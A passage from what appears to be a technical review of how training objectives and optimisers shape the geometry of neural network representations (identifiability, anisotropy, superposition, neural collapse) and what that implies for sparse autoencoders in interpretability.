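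It follows that certain linear properties hold either in all next-token predictors with the same predictions or in none of them. Suppose a linear probe on a model's representation of a text reproduces the odds of "yes" against "no" that the model would give if the text were followed by the question "Is the text written in English?". Under Marconato and colleagues' conditions, every model with the same predictions has an equivalent probe. If the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model, equal predictions guarantee the same in another model only within the part of the representation that affects predictions. Researchers still see such parallels in the directions along which whole representations vary most. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the part that predictions leave unconstrained is small in practice, perhaps because of the architecture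 or the training algorithm.

### Nearly equal predictions

Two trained networks never make exactly the same predictions, and even a small difference can undermine the proof. Suppose one model gives three labels the probabilities 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.0001, and another swaps the last two. If the first label is correct, both have the same loss. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a measure of how much two distributions differ, is only about 0.002. But the proof relies on the log-ratios of label probabilities, and the log-ratio of the two unlikely labels is 2.2 in one model and −2.2 in the other.

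Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity*, prove that two models can have arbitrarily close output distributions even when no linear map relates their representations. They construct two models whose clusters of inputs sit in different places, then lengthen all the target vectors. Both models become nearly certain of the same answers, so the KL divergence between their outputs approaches zero, but their representations stay as different as before. The paper also reports substantial differences between the representations of real classifiers that perform similarly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. In synthetic experiments, wider networks had more similar representations.

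This problem should be worst for classifiers, which can become almost certain of every training label. The next token is often hard to predict, so a language model's loss depends on more of the ratios, though it still only weakly constrains those involving very unlikely tokens.

Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, using a method that finds the linear maps under which two sets of vectors correlate best. The models' last layers correlated with each other much more strongly than three earlier layers did. That fits the theorem, which covers only the vector just before the dot product. If an earlier layer is distorted nonlinearly, the rest of the network can undo the distortion, as a masked autoencoder's decoder can. Researchers often train SAEs on earlier layers, where the theorem doesn't guarantee linear identifiability.

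### What the free linear map does to a sparse code

Even at the last layer, the loss leaves A free. Replacing f by Af and g by A⁻ᵀg leaves every dot product unchanged, because (Af)·(A⁻ᵀg) = f·g. If f(x) is a sparse sum of atoms, then

Af(x) = z₁Ad₁ + z₂Ad₂ + … + z_c Ad_c

The same atoms are active with the same strengths, apart from a rescaling if the new atoms must have unit length, but their directions change. For example, if the atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and A sends them to (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), their cosine rises from 0 to 0.8. The representation (2, 1) becomes (2.8, 0.6). The target vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67), and their dot products with the representation are still 2 and 1.

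Models that make equal predictions therefore share two conditions of the linear representation hypothesis, overcompleteness and sparsity, but the feature directions can be nearly orthogonal in one model and not in another. The models can also differ in anisotropy, since a suitable A can spread the variance evenly or concentrate nearly all of it in one direction. An invertible A keeps a unique code unique, but it can raise the coherence so much that the classical guarantee of uniqueness no longer applies.

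An SAE could in principle adapt perfectly to a change from f to Af. If an SAE for f has encoder weights W_e and decoder D, then one with encoder weights W_eA⁻¹, decoder AD and a transformed offset computes the same code from Af. But training may lead to a different solution. An error e in reconstructing f becomes Ae, so if A stretches one direction tenfold, squared errors along it count a hundred times as much. Rescaling the atoms to unit length also changes their activation strengths, which affects the sparsity penalty and which atoms a TopK encoder keeps. Two models with identical predictions can therefore yield different dictionaries, even with the same SAE design and unlimited data.

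### Representations of fixed length

Contrastive models such as CLIP remove most of this freedom by scaling every representation to length 1. If f(x) and Af(x) both have length 1, then

f(x)ᵀ(AᵀA − I)f(x) = 0

for every input, where I is the identity matrix. If the representations are varied enough, this forces AᵀA = I, which means that A is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. "Varied enough" has an exact meaning here. The symmetric matrix AᵀA − I has m(m + 1)/2 independent entries, so the proof needs that many representations that impose independent constraints. For 512 dimensions, the number is 131,328.

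The example above shows why variety matters. Its A keeps both (1, 0) and (0, 1) at length 1, so those two representations alone would not rule A out. Adding a third, (0.6, 0.8), would rule it out, because A stretches that representation from length 1 to 1.33.

Rotations preserve cosines, variance shares and squared errors. Two contrastive models with the same predictions therefore have the same coherence and anisotropy, and the best SAE for one is a rotated copy of the best SAE for the other. A rotation can still mix the neurons, which non-negative contrastive learning is designed to prevent.

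This advantage comes from the normalisation, though, not the contrastive loss. Many language models end with a layer that gives each vector a fixed length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The same argument restricts A to a rotation before the gain is applied, but the loss doesn't fix the angles afterwards, because different gains can stretch the space differently.

### From other models to the causes of the data

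In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) compare a classifier with the hidden causes of its data, rather than with another model. They assume that each image is generated from a latent unit vector z, which might encode the object's properties, by a process that loses no information. Within each class c, the density of z is proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), where v_c is the class's centre and a larger κ means a tighter cluster.

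If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule makes the true probability of class c proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). This is the shared formula with z in place of f(x) and κv_c in place of g(y), so the true probabilities can replace one of the two models in the proof. A classifier that matches them must therefore represent z up to a linear map, provided that there are enough well-spread classes and that every class has the same round shape. This result is incompatible with complete neural collapse, which would erase all variation within a class.

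In simulations with 100 classes, a linear map from the classifier's representation explained 99.8% of the variance in five latent variables. When there were 20 variables, it explained 82.1%. With five variables but much tighter clusters, it explained 65.5%. Tight clusters make the labels nearly certain, so the drop with tighter clusters fits Nielsen and colleagues' argument.

Tests on images are harder to interpret. Reizinger and colleagues trained a network to recognise which of three shapes appeared in each image from dSprites, a set of simple drawings. A linear readout from the network then predicted the shape's horizontal position with a correlation of 0.99. The theorem cannot explain this result, because three classes fix at most two directions and position doesn't help to name the shape. The architecture may have preserved information that was already easy to read, since a linear readout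 from the raw pixels reached 0.92.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, derive a related result for next-token prediction. They assume that discrete concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generate both the context and the next token. Under their conditions,

f(x) ≈ Aℓ(x) + b

where ℓ(x) lists the log-probability of every combination of concepts, given the context. Ten yes-or-no concepts give 1,024 entries. A log-probability is zero only when the combination is certain, so ℓ(x) is dense. The result supports linearity but gives no reason to expect a sparse code.

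The conditions are also strict. The text must almost determine the concepts, and replacing one of the tokens used in the proof with another must barely change the concepts' probabilities. Because A depends on those changes in probability, the assumption that makes the error small also shrinks the term that is supposed to dominate.

Liu and colleagues used their theory to test four kinds of SAE on the last layers of three Pythia language models. For each of 27 binary concepts, they looked for the atom that best tracked a linear probe's estimate of the concept's probability. The average correlation was below 0.8 for every SAE. Some of the shortfall may come from the probes, which are only estimates.

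### From a linear mixture to individual features

Even if a representation is a linear map of the true causes, each neuron may mix many of them. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) examines what else is needed to separate them. In its set-up, n latent variables z determine the label probabilities through softmax(W\*z), and the network has m dimensions. The important number is n′, the rank of W\*, which is the number of independent combinations of latent variables that affect the label.

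If m is at least n′, every optimal encoder computes Az plus a part that does not affect the output. If m is smaller, the network cannot match the true probabilities, and the best encoder is generally nonlinear. In simulations with n′ = 8, nonlinear encoders beat linear ones when m was 2, 4 or 6, and both were almost perfect when m was 8 or 10.

This does not rule out superposition, because there can be far more latent variables than dimensions as long as n′ is no larger than m. The proof of nonlinearity also assumes that the latent variables fill a region of space, which exactly sparse variables do not. For GPT-2 small, the linear result would require the odds of all next tokens to depend on at most 768 independent combinations of latent variables, and nobody knows whether real text meets that requirement.

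Zhou and Klindt's first way to obtain individual features involves no superposition. They assume that the label causes the latent variables, as when someone decides on a digit and then writes it. The latent variables are non-negative and exponentially distributed within each class, and there are as many neurons as latent variables. If the activations are also non-negative, every entry of A must be non-negative. Zhou and Klindt then fix the total within-class variance and choose the encoder with the lowest average squared activation. Any neuron that mixes two latent variables adds a positive cross-term to that average, so each neuron in the chosen encoder represents one variable.

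In simulations with five latent variables, only 3 of 10 networks came close to this solution within a million updates. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, all 10 did. Non-negative activations mattered less than the theorem suggests, since networks with unrestricted outputs also separated the variables well under weight decay. Non-negative latent variables were essential, however. Flipping the signs of half of the values reduced the average correlation between neurons and their matched variables from 0.99 to 0.05.

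The other route allows superposition and is closer to the case for SAEs. The latent variables cause the label, at most k of them are active at once, and the label depends on them only through a compressed vector A\*z. A\* must not map any non-zero vector with 2k or fewer active entries to zero. Zhou and Klindt prove that the learned A discards exactly the same information as A\*, so the sparse code is still unique and someone who knows A can recover z.

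An SAE also has to learn the dictionary A, which the theorem does not cover. Zhou and Klindt tested this step with 16 latent variables in eight dimensions. When they supplied the dictionary, sparse decoding recovered the variables almost perfectly with one, two or three active. When an algorithm had to learn the dictionary from the representations, the average correlation with the true variables was about 0.86 with one active variable and notably lower with more. One active variable should be the easiest case, because every representation then lies along a single atom. The encoder was linear by design, so the experiment did not test whether a deep network would learn such a representation.

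## How does next-token prediction arrange features?

The next-token loss depends on a model's last layer only through dot products with the token vectors, so many arrangements of features give the same loss. Trained language models still have a recognisable geometry, which comes partly from the loss and partly from the optimiser, the architecture or the data.

GPT-2 small computes each token's logit as the dot product of the context's representation with that token's vector. It has about 50,000 token vectors in 768 dimensions, so by the Welch bound, at least one pair must have an absolute cosine of at least 0.036. The model therefore can't raise one token's logit without changing the logits of others. Some of this overlap is useful, since "couch" can usually appear wherever "sofa" can, but the rest is interference.

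### Rare tokens and the narrow cone

The usual explanation for the narrow cone, known as representation degeneration, starts from the gradient. Each step of gradient descent moves the correct token's vector towards the context's representation, in proportion to 1 minus the probability the model gave that token. It moves every other token's vector away from the representation, in proportion to that token's own probability. A rare token is almost never correct, so nearly all of its updates push it away from the current context. If the contexts' representations share a component, the rare tokens' vectors all drift in the direction opposite to that component.

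An experiment in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) supports the emphasis on rare tokens. Freezing the rare tokens' vectors during training reduced degeneration across the whole vocabulary, including the common tokens.

But plain gradient descent, with or without momentum, never moves the mean token vector. As Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) point out in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, the updates to all the token vectors add up to zero. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 and two others 0.3 and 0.1. Their vectors move by 0.4h, −0.3h and −0.1h, times the learning rate, so their mean stays the same.

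Most language models train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. On Adam's first step, every coordinate with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount. In the example, one vector moves towards h and two move away, all by equal steps, so the mean moves away. Later in training, the running average of a token's squared gradient is roughly proportional to the token's frequency. The vectors of rare tokens therefore move further relative to their gradients, and the updates no longer cancel.

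*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) examines sign descent, a simpler relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient. In a model that learns only token frequencies, sign descent lowers the logit of any token that appears in fewer than half of the batches. The logit keeps falling at a constant expected rate, however improbable the token already is, because every batch without the token lowers it by a full step.

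Adding the same vector to every output vector changes no probability, so the loss can't correct such a shift. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested the optimiser's role with Coupled Adam, which averages the estimate of squared gradients over the vocabulary so that all tokens have the same effective learning rate.

| Model and training data | Optimiser for token vectors | Test loss | Length of the mean vector ÷ average length |
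|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters, 20 billion tokens | Adam | 3.03 | 0.82 |
| Same | Coupled Adam | 2.97 | 0.03 |
| Same | Gradient descent with momentum | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| 2.6 billion parameters, 210 billion tokens | Adam | 2.131 | 0.41 |
| Same | Coupled Adam | 2.129 | 0.14 |

The two larger models have almost the same loss, but in one the shared shift is about three times as large relative to the vectors. The objective, data and architecture are the same, so the optimiser accounts for most of the shift. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that the remainder comes from weight tying, which uses one table of vectors for both input and output tokens, but they did not test this.

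In 2021, Biś and colleagues showed that the token vectors spread almost evenly around their own mean, which lies far from the origin. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) recounts that researchers in 2019 had believed the vectors occupied a narrow cone.

### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

But SAEs train on the representations inside a model, and these can be anisotropic for other reasons. Ethayarajh measured GPT-2, BERT and ELMo, an older recurrent model. The average cosine was above zero in every layer of all three except ELMo's input layer, which ignores context. He suggested that high anisotropy is inherent to adding context to word vectors, or at least a by-product of it.

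In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) attribute anisotropy to attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between positions. They first argue that anisotropy also occurs where rare word pieces cannot be the cause. ByT5, CANINE-c and MANTa-LM read and predict single bytes or characters, but appeared even more anisotropic than character-based models that predict words or word pieces. In three families of speech models, the average cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer.

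Their second argument is about the mechanism. Attention compares a query vector at one position with key vectors at the others, and a softmax turns the dot products into weights. If queries and keys drift along a common axis, their dot products grow and the weights become sharper, so a few positions get most of the attention. Godey and colleagues found both changes in the training checkpoints of a BERT model. When they added a shared vector to the inputs of an untrained transformer block, its attention also became sharper.

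These results make attention a plausible contributor to anisotropy, but "inherent" is too strong. One of the image transformers tested, MiT, was isotropic, and another, ViT, had a low average cosine throughout. ELMo's anisotropy arose without self-attention.

Machina and Mercer disagreed in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers* (2024). According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, Machina and Mercer found that large Pythia models, a family of openly released language models, were more isotropic than similar models. They attributed this to Pythia's separate tables for input and output tokens. That fits the account based on Adam, since separate tables keep the drift of the output vectors out of the model's input. Anisotropy can vary greatly between language models. Among six recent large models in *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), the token embeddings of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from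 OpenAI, were about 60 times as anisotropic as those of the next most anisotropic model.

The answer also depends on the layer and the measure. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single direction holds about 96% of the variance in the middle layers of Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. In Pythia-1.4B, the dominant direction's share falls to 11% by the final layer. One direction can hold most of the variance even when the average cosine is low. For example, if 1% of tokens have representations of length 100 along one direction, and the rest have length 1 and point in random directions, that one direction holds 99% of the variance. The average cosine is only about 0.0001, because two random tokens are almost never both from the 1%.

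Delisle and Tan trace this concentration to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the representation, often at only a few token positions. Early layers produce them, and they attract attention to those positions. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first position of each text reduces the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stays at 99.7% even without the first position.

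### Anisotropy and the direction of the gradient

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, study how such concentration develops during training. They first tracked token embeddings across the later checkpoints of Pythia, SmolLM2 and EuroBERT, and measured how far each embedding was from its average position. In Pythia and SmolLM2, which predict the next token, this distance correlated at about −0.5 with the logarithm of the token's frequency, so common tokens tended to move less. In the two EuroBERT models, the correlations were about −0.2 and 0.1. EuroBERT learns by masked prediction, but it also uses data balanced across languages, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the objective.

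In their theory, the representations near a common token lie on a slightly curved sheet. A point on the sheet at a small distance t from the token's usual position is off the flat tangent plane by about half the curvature times t². If t is 0.1 and the curvature is 1, that is 0.005, a twentieth of t. The gradient of a layer's weights is proportional to the layer's input, so weights that read directions along the sheet get updates roughly 20 times as large as weights that read perpendicular directions. Later activations then depend more on the directions along the sheet, which strengthens the effect.

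A test of this on ten models compared the gradient along the main directions of the activations from early checkpoints with the gradient along an equal number of perpendicular directions. In the middle layer of EuroBERT-610m, the main directions had 21 times as much squared gradient per dimension early in training and 2.3 times as much late in training. In the other models, the early ratios were often ten or more.

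Some of this difference is almost automatic, because a weight gradient is a sum of products of an error signal and the layer's input, so it tends to be largest along the directions in which the input varies most. The perpendicular directions have less variance by construction. The test is therefore good evidence that gradients reinforce an existing concentration, but weaker evidence about how that concentration began.

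### Superposition and the width of a model

If interference between features limits a language model, widening the model should reduce its loss in a predictable way. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, work out the prediction in a version of the toy model where feature i occurs with frequency proportional to 1/i^α. They use weight decay to control the amount of superposition. Positive decay shrinks rare features' vectors to zero, while negative decay pulls every feature's vector towards length 1.

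Under weak superposition, the network stores the most common features cleanly and drops the rest, so its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. When α is above 1 and the network stores exactly m features in m dimensions, the loss falls as m^−(α − 1). At α = 1.2, doubling m lowers the loss by only 13%.

Under strong superposition, the network stores all features, and the loss comes from their overlaps. The typical squared overlap is about 1/m, where m is the width, so doubling the width halves the loss. This holds for many distributions of feature frequency. When the frequencies are very skewed (α above about 1.5), the loss falls faster.

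For real models, Liu, Liu and Gore treat tokens as the features and the rows of the output table as their directions. In OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the mean squared cosine between token vectors was roughly 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on width fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04). From published results on the Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88. Token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1, so weak superposition would predict a much slower fall.

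The measured overlaps are weak evidence about training, because random directions in m dimensions also have a mean squared cosine of 1/m. The overlaps also fit poorly with a strong shared shift. An average cosine of 0.3 would make the mean squared cosine at least 0.09, compared with 0.0013 for random directions in 768 dimensions. A shared shift cancels in the softmax, so only the overlaps that remain after subtracting the mean affect predictions.

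The exponent is better evidence, but it is indirect because wider models are usually deeper too, and the argument depends on the loss from limited depth falling at a similar rate. Neither measurement covers the internal features that an SAE is meant to recover, such as the language of a text.

Language models store every token, whereas the toy model often drops rare features. Liu, Liu and Gore suggest that cross-entropy may be responsible, though they did not test this. In the toy model, a dropped feature adds only its own error. In a softmax without biases, a token with a zero vector has a logit of 0 in every context, so the model can make it improbable only by raising other logits. The model can lower the token's probability more directly by giving it a vector that points away from most contexts. If this is right, the training objective favours superposition at the output.

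### Semantic structure before collapse

A long context rarely occurs twice in the training data, so it usually appears with only one next token. For data like this, the theory of neural collapse predicts that contexts with the same next token end up with the same last-layer representation, and that the representations for different next tokens end up equally far apart. The representations would then lose any similarity in meaning between contexts with different next tokens, yet language models clearly represent such similarities.

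In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied this conflict in small transformers trained on artificial languages. The simplest language has two colours and four shapes. Each input consists of a unique number, a shade such as "dark red" and a variant of a shape such as "small circle". The model must predict one of eight labels, such as "red circle". Under the loss, "red circle" is no closer to "red square" than to "blue star".

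Zhao and colleagues tracked the geometry by computing the inner products between all 800 last-layer representations. They compared these with two ideal patterns: a semantic pattern based on the number of shared attributes, and a label pattern based only on whether the labels match. Early in training, around epoch 30, some models matched the semantic pattern with a correlation close to 1. By epoch 10,000, this match had weakened and the representations had moved towards the label pattern. Larger models matched the semantic pattern more closely early on and later moved further towards the label pattern, so the early structure was not a result of limited space.

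The two patterns call for different dictionaries. In the semantic phase, each representation is roughly the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, so six atoms are enough, with two active at a time. After collapse, the natural dictionary has eight atoms, one per label, and neither "red" nor "circle" has an atom of its own.

A simpler model helps explain the early phase. It adds up one learned vector per input token, scales the sum to length 1 and predicts the label from it. "Dark red" and "light red" occur with the same set of labels, so their vectors receive similar updates and become similar. All red inputs then share a component, whatever their shape. Zhao and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the starting point, the first training step favours the semantic pattern, while the lowest possible loss requires the collapsed one. Without the scaling to length 1,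 the semantic geometry persists.

The same sequence appeared in two more complex languages, one with a fixed sentence template and the other with a tree-like grammar in which the position of the relevant word varies. The collapse was less complete in these languages. In the tree language, models with only 8 or 16 dimensions kept more of the semantic structure.

Large language models usually see most of their training text once or a few times, whereas these small models saw the same examples thousands of times. Short contexts in real text also recur with different next tokens, so keeping similar contexts close together can directly lower the loss. Both differences make a full collapse less likely in practice, but Zhao and colleagues leave training on fresh data to future work. They also found that semantic structure can stay visible in earlier layers, where many SAEs are trained, after it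 has weakened in the last layer.

### What dominant directions do to a sparse autoencoder

An SAE's offset can absorb a shared shift but not massive activations, which vary between tokens and so dominate the variance that the reconstruction loss measures. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models, in which one direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. If w is that share, the unexplained part of the total variance is

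U = w·U₁ + (1 − w)·U₂

where U₁ is the unexplained fraction along the dominant direction and U₂ the unexplained fraction of everything else. The SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so U is close to (1 − w)·U₂. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

The dominant direction also affects which atoms seem important. Delisle and Tan ranked atoms by how much the language model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. They then checked how many of the top 50 had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in a dictionary trained from another seed.

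| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | Top-50 atoms that recur, TopK | Top-50 atoms that recur, ReLU with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56% | 97% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 80.5% | 97% |

In GPT-2, 50 random atoms would give about 23 matches, compared with 3 for the TopK dictionary's top 50. This happens because a TopK encoder can rebuild one direction in many equally good ways. Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0) and the representation is (10, 0). One atom along (1, 0) with strength 10 reproduces it. The atoms (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with strength 6.25, also reproduce it because their second coordinates cancel. TopK limits only the number of active atoms, so training with different seeds can produce different sets. An ℓ₁ penalty would be 12.5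 for the pair and 10 for the single atom, so it favours the aligned solution.

The example also explains the large effects of ablation. Removing one atom of the pair leaves (5, −3.75), which weakens the signal in the first coordinate and adds a false one in the second. In four of the models, removing only the part of a top atom's contribution that lay outside the dominant direction caused 88% to 100% of the damage. Such atoms make up about 1% of a dictionary, but in the most affected models they fill the top of the ranking.

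Delisle and Tan correct for the dominant component by subtracting it before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 atoms that recur from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside the dominant direction fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models. The correction also improved results on a causal test, in which five selected atoms had to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" when the subject changed, but not when another noun did. The success rate rose from 0% to 37.5% in Pythia-1.4B, but only to 7.1% in GPT-2 and 2.0% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

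Even without removing the dominant direction, atoms nearly perpendicular to it recur at the dictionary's ordinary rate, so the dictionary still recovers many features outside that direction. But that rate is only 44% to 68%, and removing the dominant direction hardly changes it. The problem also occurs in models trained without next-token prediction. In DINOv2, one direction holds 96.2% of the variance of the patch representations. Adding "register" tokens, which can hold the network's large activations instead, reduces that share to about 4%.

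## How does training on class labels arrange features?

A classifier is trained only to predict each image's label, and training often continues long after the network labels every training image correctly. During this late phase, the last layer tends towards neural collapse, where all images of a class have the same representation. Researchers first described neural collapse in image classifiers, but the small language models of Zhao and colleagues also moved towards it.

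### Four changes late in training

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 classifiers from three families of convolutional network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image collections, from the handwritten digits of MNIST to ImageNet. Every class had the same number of training images. Each network made 300 or 350 passes through the data. The loss kept falling even when almost no errors remained, because a network can always become more confident. Four changes went with this:

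- The representations of a class's training images converged on their average, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the average of all images, approached equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible.
- The classifier's weight vector for each class came to point along that class's centred mean.
- The classifier's choice increasingly agreed with simply picking the nearest class mean.

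The shape in the second item is a simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. If every pair of C unit vectors has the same cosine q, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)q. This squared length can't be negative, so q can't be lower than −1/(C − 1). Collapse reaches this limit, which is −0.11 for ten classes and −0.001 for 1,000.

Most theory of collapse starts from the unconstrained features model, which Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020) introduced in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*. It treats each training image's last-layer vector as a free variable, as if the earlier layers could produce any vector for any image. The first change is then easy to derive for cross-entropy. With the classifier's weights fixed, the loss is a convex function of the vector, so replacing a class's vectors with their average never raises the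 total loss. With any added penalty on squared length, the replacement lowers the total unless the vectors were already identical. The argument's weakness is that it doesn't involve the pixels, from which a real network has to compute the vectors.

The simplex also depends on subtracting the overall mean. Ten perpendicular vectors of equal length have pairwise cosines of 0, but subtracting their average changes the cosines to −0.11. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) proves that, in the unconstrained model with squared error, the uncentred class means change from a simplex to a perpendicular set as the penalty on the classifier's bias grows. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) also finds perpendicular means in two-layer networks whose activations cannot be negative. An SAE can fit such data with its offset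 at the overall mean and slightly overlapping atoms, or with no offset and perpendicular atoms. The coherence of its dictionary therefore depends partly on where training puts the offset.

### More classes than a simplex can hold

A simplex in m dimensions can have at most m + 1 points. ResNet-50 has enough dimensions for the means of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to form one, but ViT-B/16 has only 768, so its class means cannot.

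*Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the class means then spread as evenly as possible over a sphere, as if they repelled one another. In a network with a two-dimensional last layer, the ten MNIST digits spread around a circle, and their average repulsion came close to the calculated minimum. Networks with 64 and 128 dimensions also reached low repulsion on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, but this is weaker evidence because randomly initialised classifier weights are already almost evenly spread in so many dimensions.

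Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, argue that networks trained with weight decay do not space a large number of classes evenly. They instead fix the length of every vector at 1 and predict that the class vectors will form a softmax code, the arrangement that maximises the smallest distance between any class vector and the weighted averages of the others. They tested this by training a ResNet-18 with ten-dimensional features on CIFAR-100. Within-class variation fell towards zero and the class vectors approached a softmax code, as long as the temperature, the number that divides the logits before the softmax, was low.

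All pairs of classes in a simplex are equally far apart, so the arrangement contains no information about which classes are alike. In a softmax code with many classes, some pairs are closer than others. Jiang and colleagues found that similar classes, such as cat and dog, often had the closer vectors, and that forcing a different assignment made the model worse.

*Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) identifies the softmax codes exactly when the number of classes is between m + 2 and 2m, where m is the number of dimensions. This range includes 1,000 classes in 768 dimensions. Within it, the largest cosine between two class vectors cannot be below 0, and the softmax codes are exactly the arrangements that reach 0. For example, the 768 axes and their opposites give 1,536 directions, and any 1,000 of these form a softmax code.

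With 1,000 classes in 768 dimensions, the softmax codes with the lowest cross-entropy divide the classes into 1,000 − 768 = 232 groups. Each group forms a simplex perpendicular to all the others. At high temperature the groups are as equal in size as possible, while at low temperature one group is very large and the rest are pairs of classes pointing in opposite directions.

| Arrangement of 1,000 classes | Dimensions | Largest cosine | Coherence |
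|---|---|---|---|
| One simplex | 999 | −0.001 | 0.001 |
| 160 groups of four and 72 of five | 768 | 0 | 0.33 |
| One group of 538 and 231 opposite pairs | 768 | 0 | 1 |

Losing 231 dimensions hardly changes the largest cosine but greatly increases coherence. The Welch bound would allow a coherence as low as 0.017. Cross-entropy does not favour such a low value, because a negative cosine helps the classifier by lowering a wrong class's logit, even if it raises coherence. A softmax classifier can therefore be optimal without the near-orthogonality that the linear representation hypothesis requires. These results apply only approximately to ordinary image classifiers, because their class vectors do not have fixed lengths.

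### Depth can favour fewer dimensions

A simplex may not be the best arrangement for a deep network, even when one would fit. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) add several linear layers to the unconstrained features model and train it with cross-entropy and no weight decay. They prove that collapse is no longer the best solution with three or more weight matrices and at least four classes, or with two matrices and at least six classes. Collapse remains a local optimum, so training can still end there.

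This happens because a product of matrices is larger when they all concentrate on a few directions. Suppose each weight matrix, and the matrix of free features, has a norm of 1 spread equally over r directions. With L weight matrices, the logits have a norm of r^(−L/2). Full collapse of ten classes needs nine directions, so with four weight matrices the norm is 1/81. An arrangement in a plane uses two directions, so the norm is 1/4, about 20 times as large. Larger logits mean more confident predictions and a lower training loss, even though the classes are separated by smaller angles.

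In the limit of great depth, and under some symmetry assumptions, the best arrangement spaces the class vectors evenly around a circle. This is the softmax code for two dimensions, even though the layer has many more. With ten classes, neighbouring vectors have a cosine of 0.81, compared with −0.11 in a simplex. Each class vector is 0.62 times the sum of its two neighbours, so a dictionary that allows two active atoms could reconstruct all ten classes with atoms for only five, taking alternate classes around the circle.

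In experiments with ten classes, deeper models did converge on fewer dimensions. But Garrod and colleagues also found that random initialisation pushes very wide networks towards ordinary collapse, which may explain why ordinary collapse is so common in practice. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) concludes that collapse is the global optimum for these architectures, which have skip connections, so the advantage of using few directions may be limited to networks without them.

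### What a dictionary finds after collapse

After full collapse, every representation is the overall mean plus one of C fixed vectors. An SAE can reconstruct these representations perfectly with one atom per class and one atom active per image. For ten classes, the coherence is at most 0.11 and the classical guarantee would cover up to four active atoms, so finding the code is easy. But the active atom identifies only the image's class, which the classifier's output already gives.

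Two conditions of the linear representation hypothesis, overcompleteness and sparsity, also apply differently to a classifier than to a language model. With ten classes and 512 dimensions, there are far fewer features than dimensions, so overcompleteness fails, while sparsity holds in an extreme form. If the dictionary still has thousands of atoms, most have no feature left to represent, and they may stay inactive, duplicate the class atoms or split them.

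An SAE can find more than labels only if collapse is incomplete. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) notes that collapse requires noise-free labels and balanced classes that are few enough for the layer. Many tasks don't meet these conditions. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that in Papyan and colleagues' data, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance was about 0.0001 on MNIST but above 1 on ImageNet. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), which studied ResNet-50 on images and BERT on text, concludes that standard training may not produce collapse at all. A small vision transformer in *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) came close to collapse on MNIST but did not reach the study's strict threshold within 800 passes through the data. The strength of weight decay also affects how far collapse goes.

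### Structure that survives inside a class

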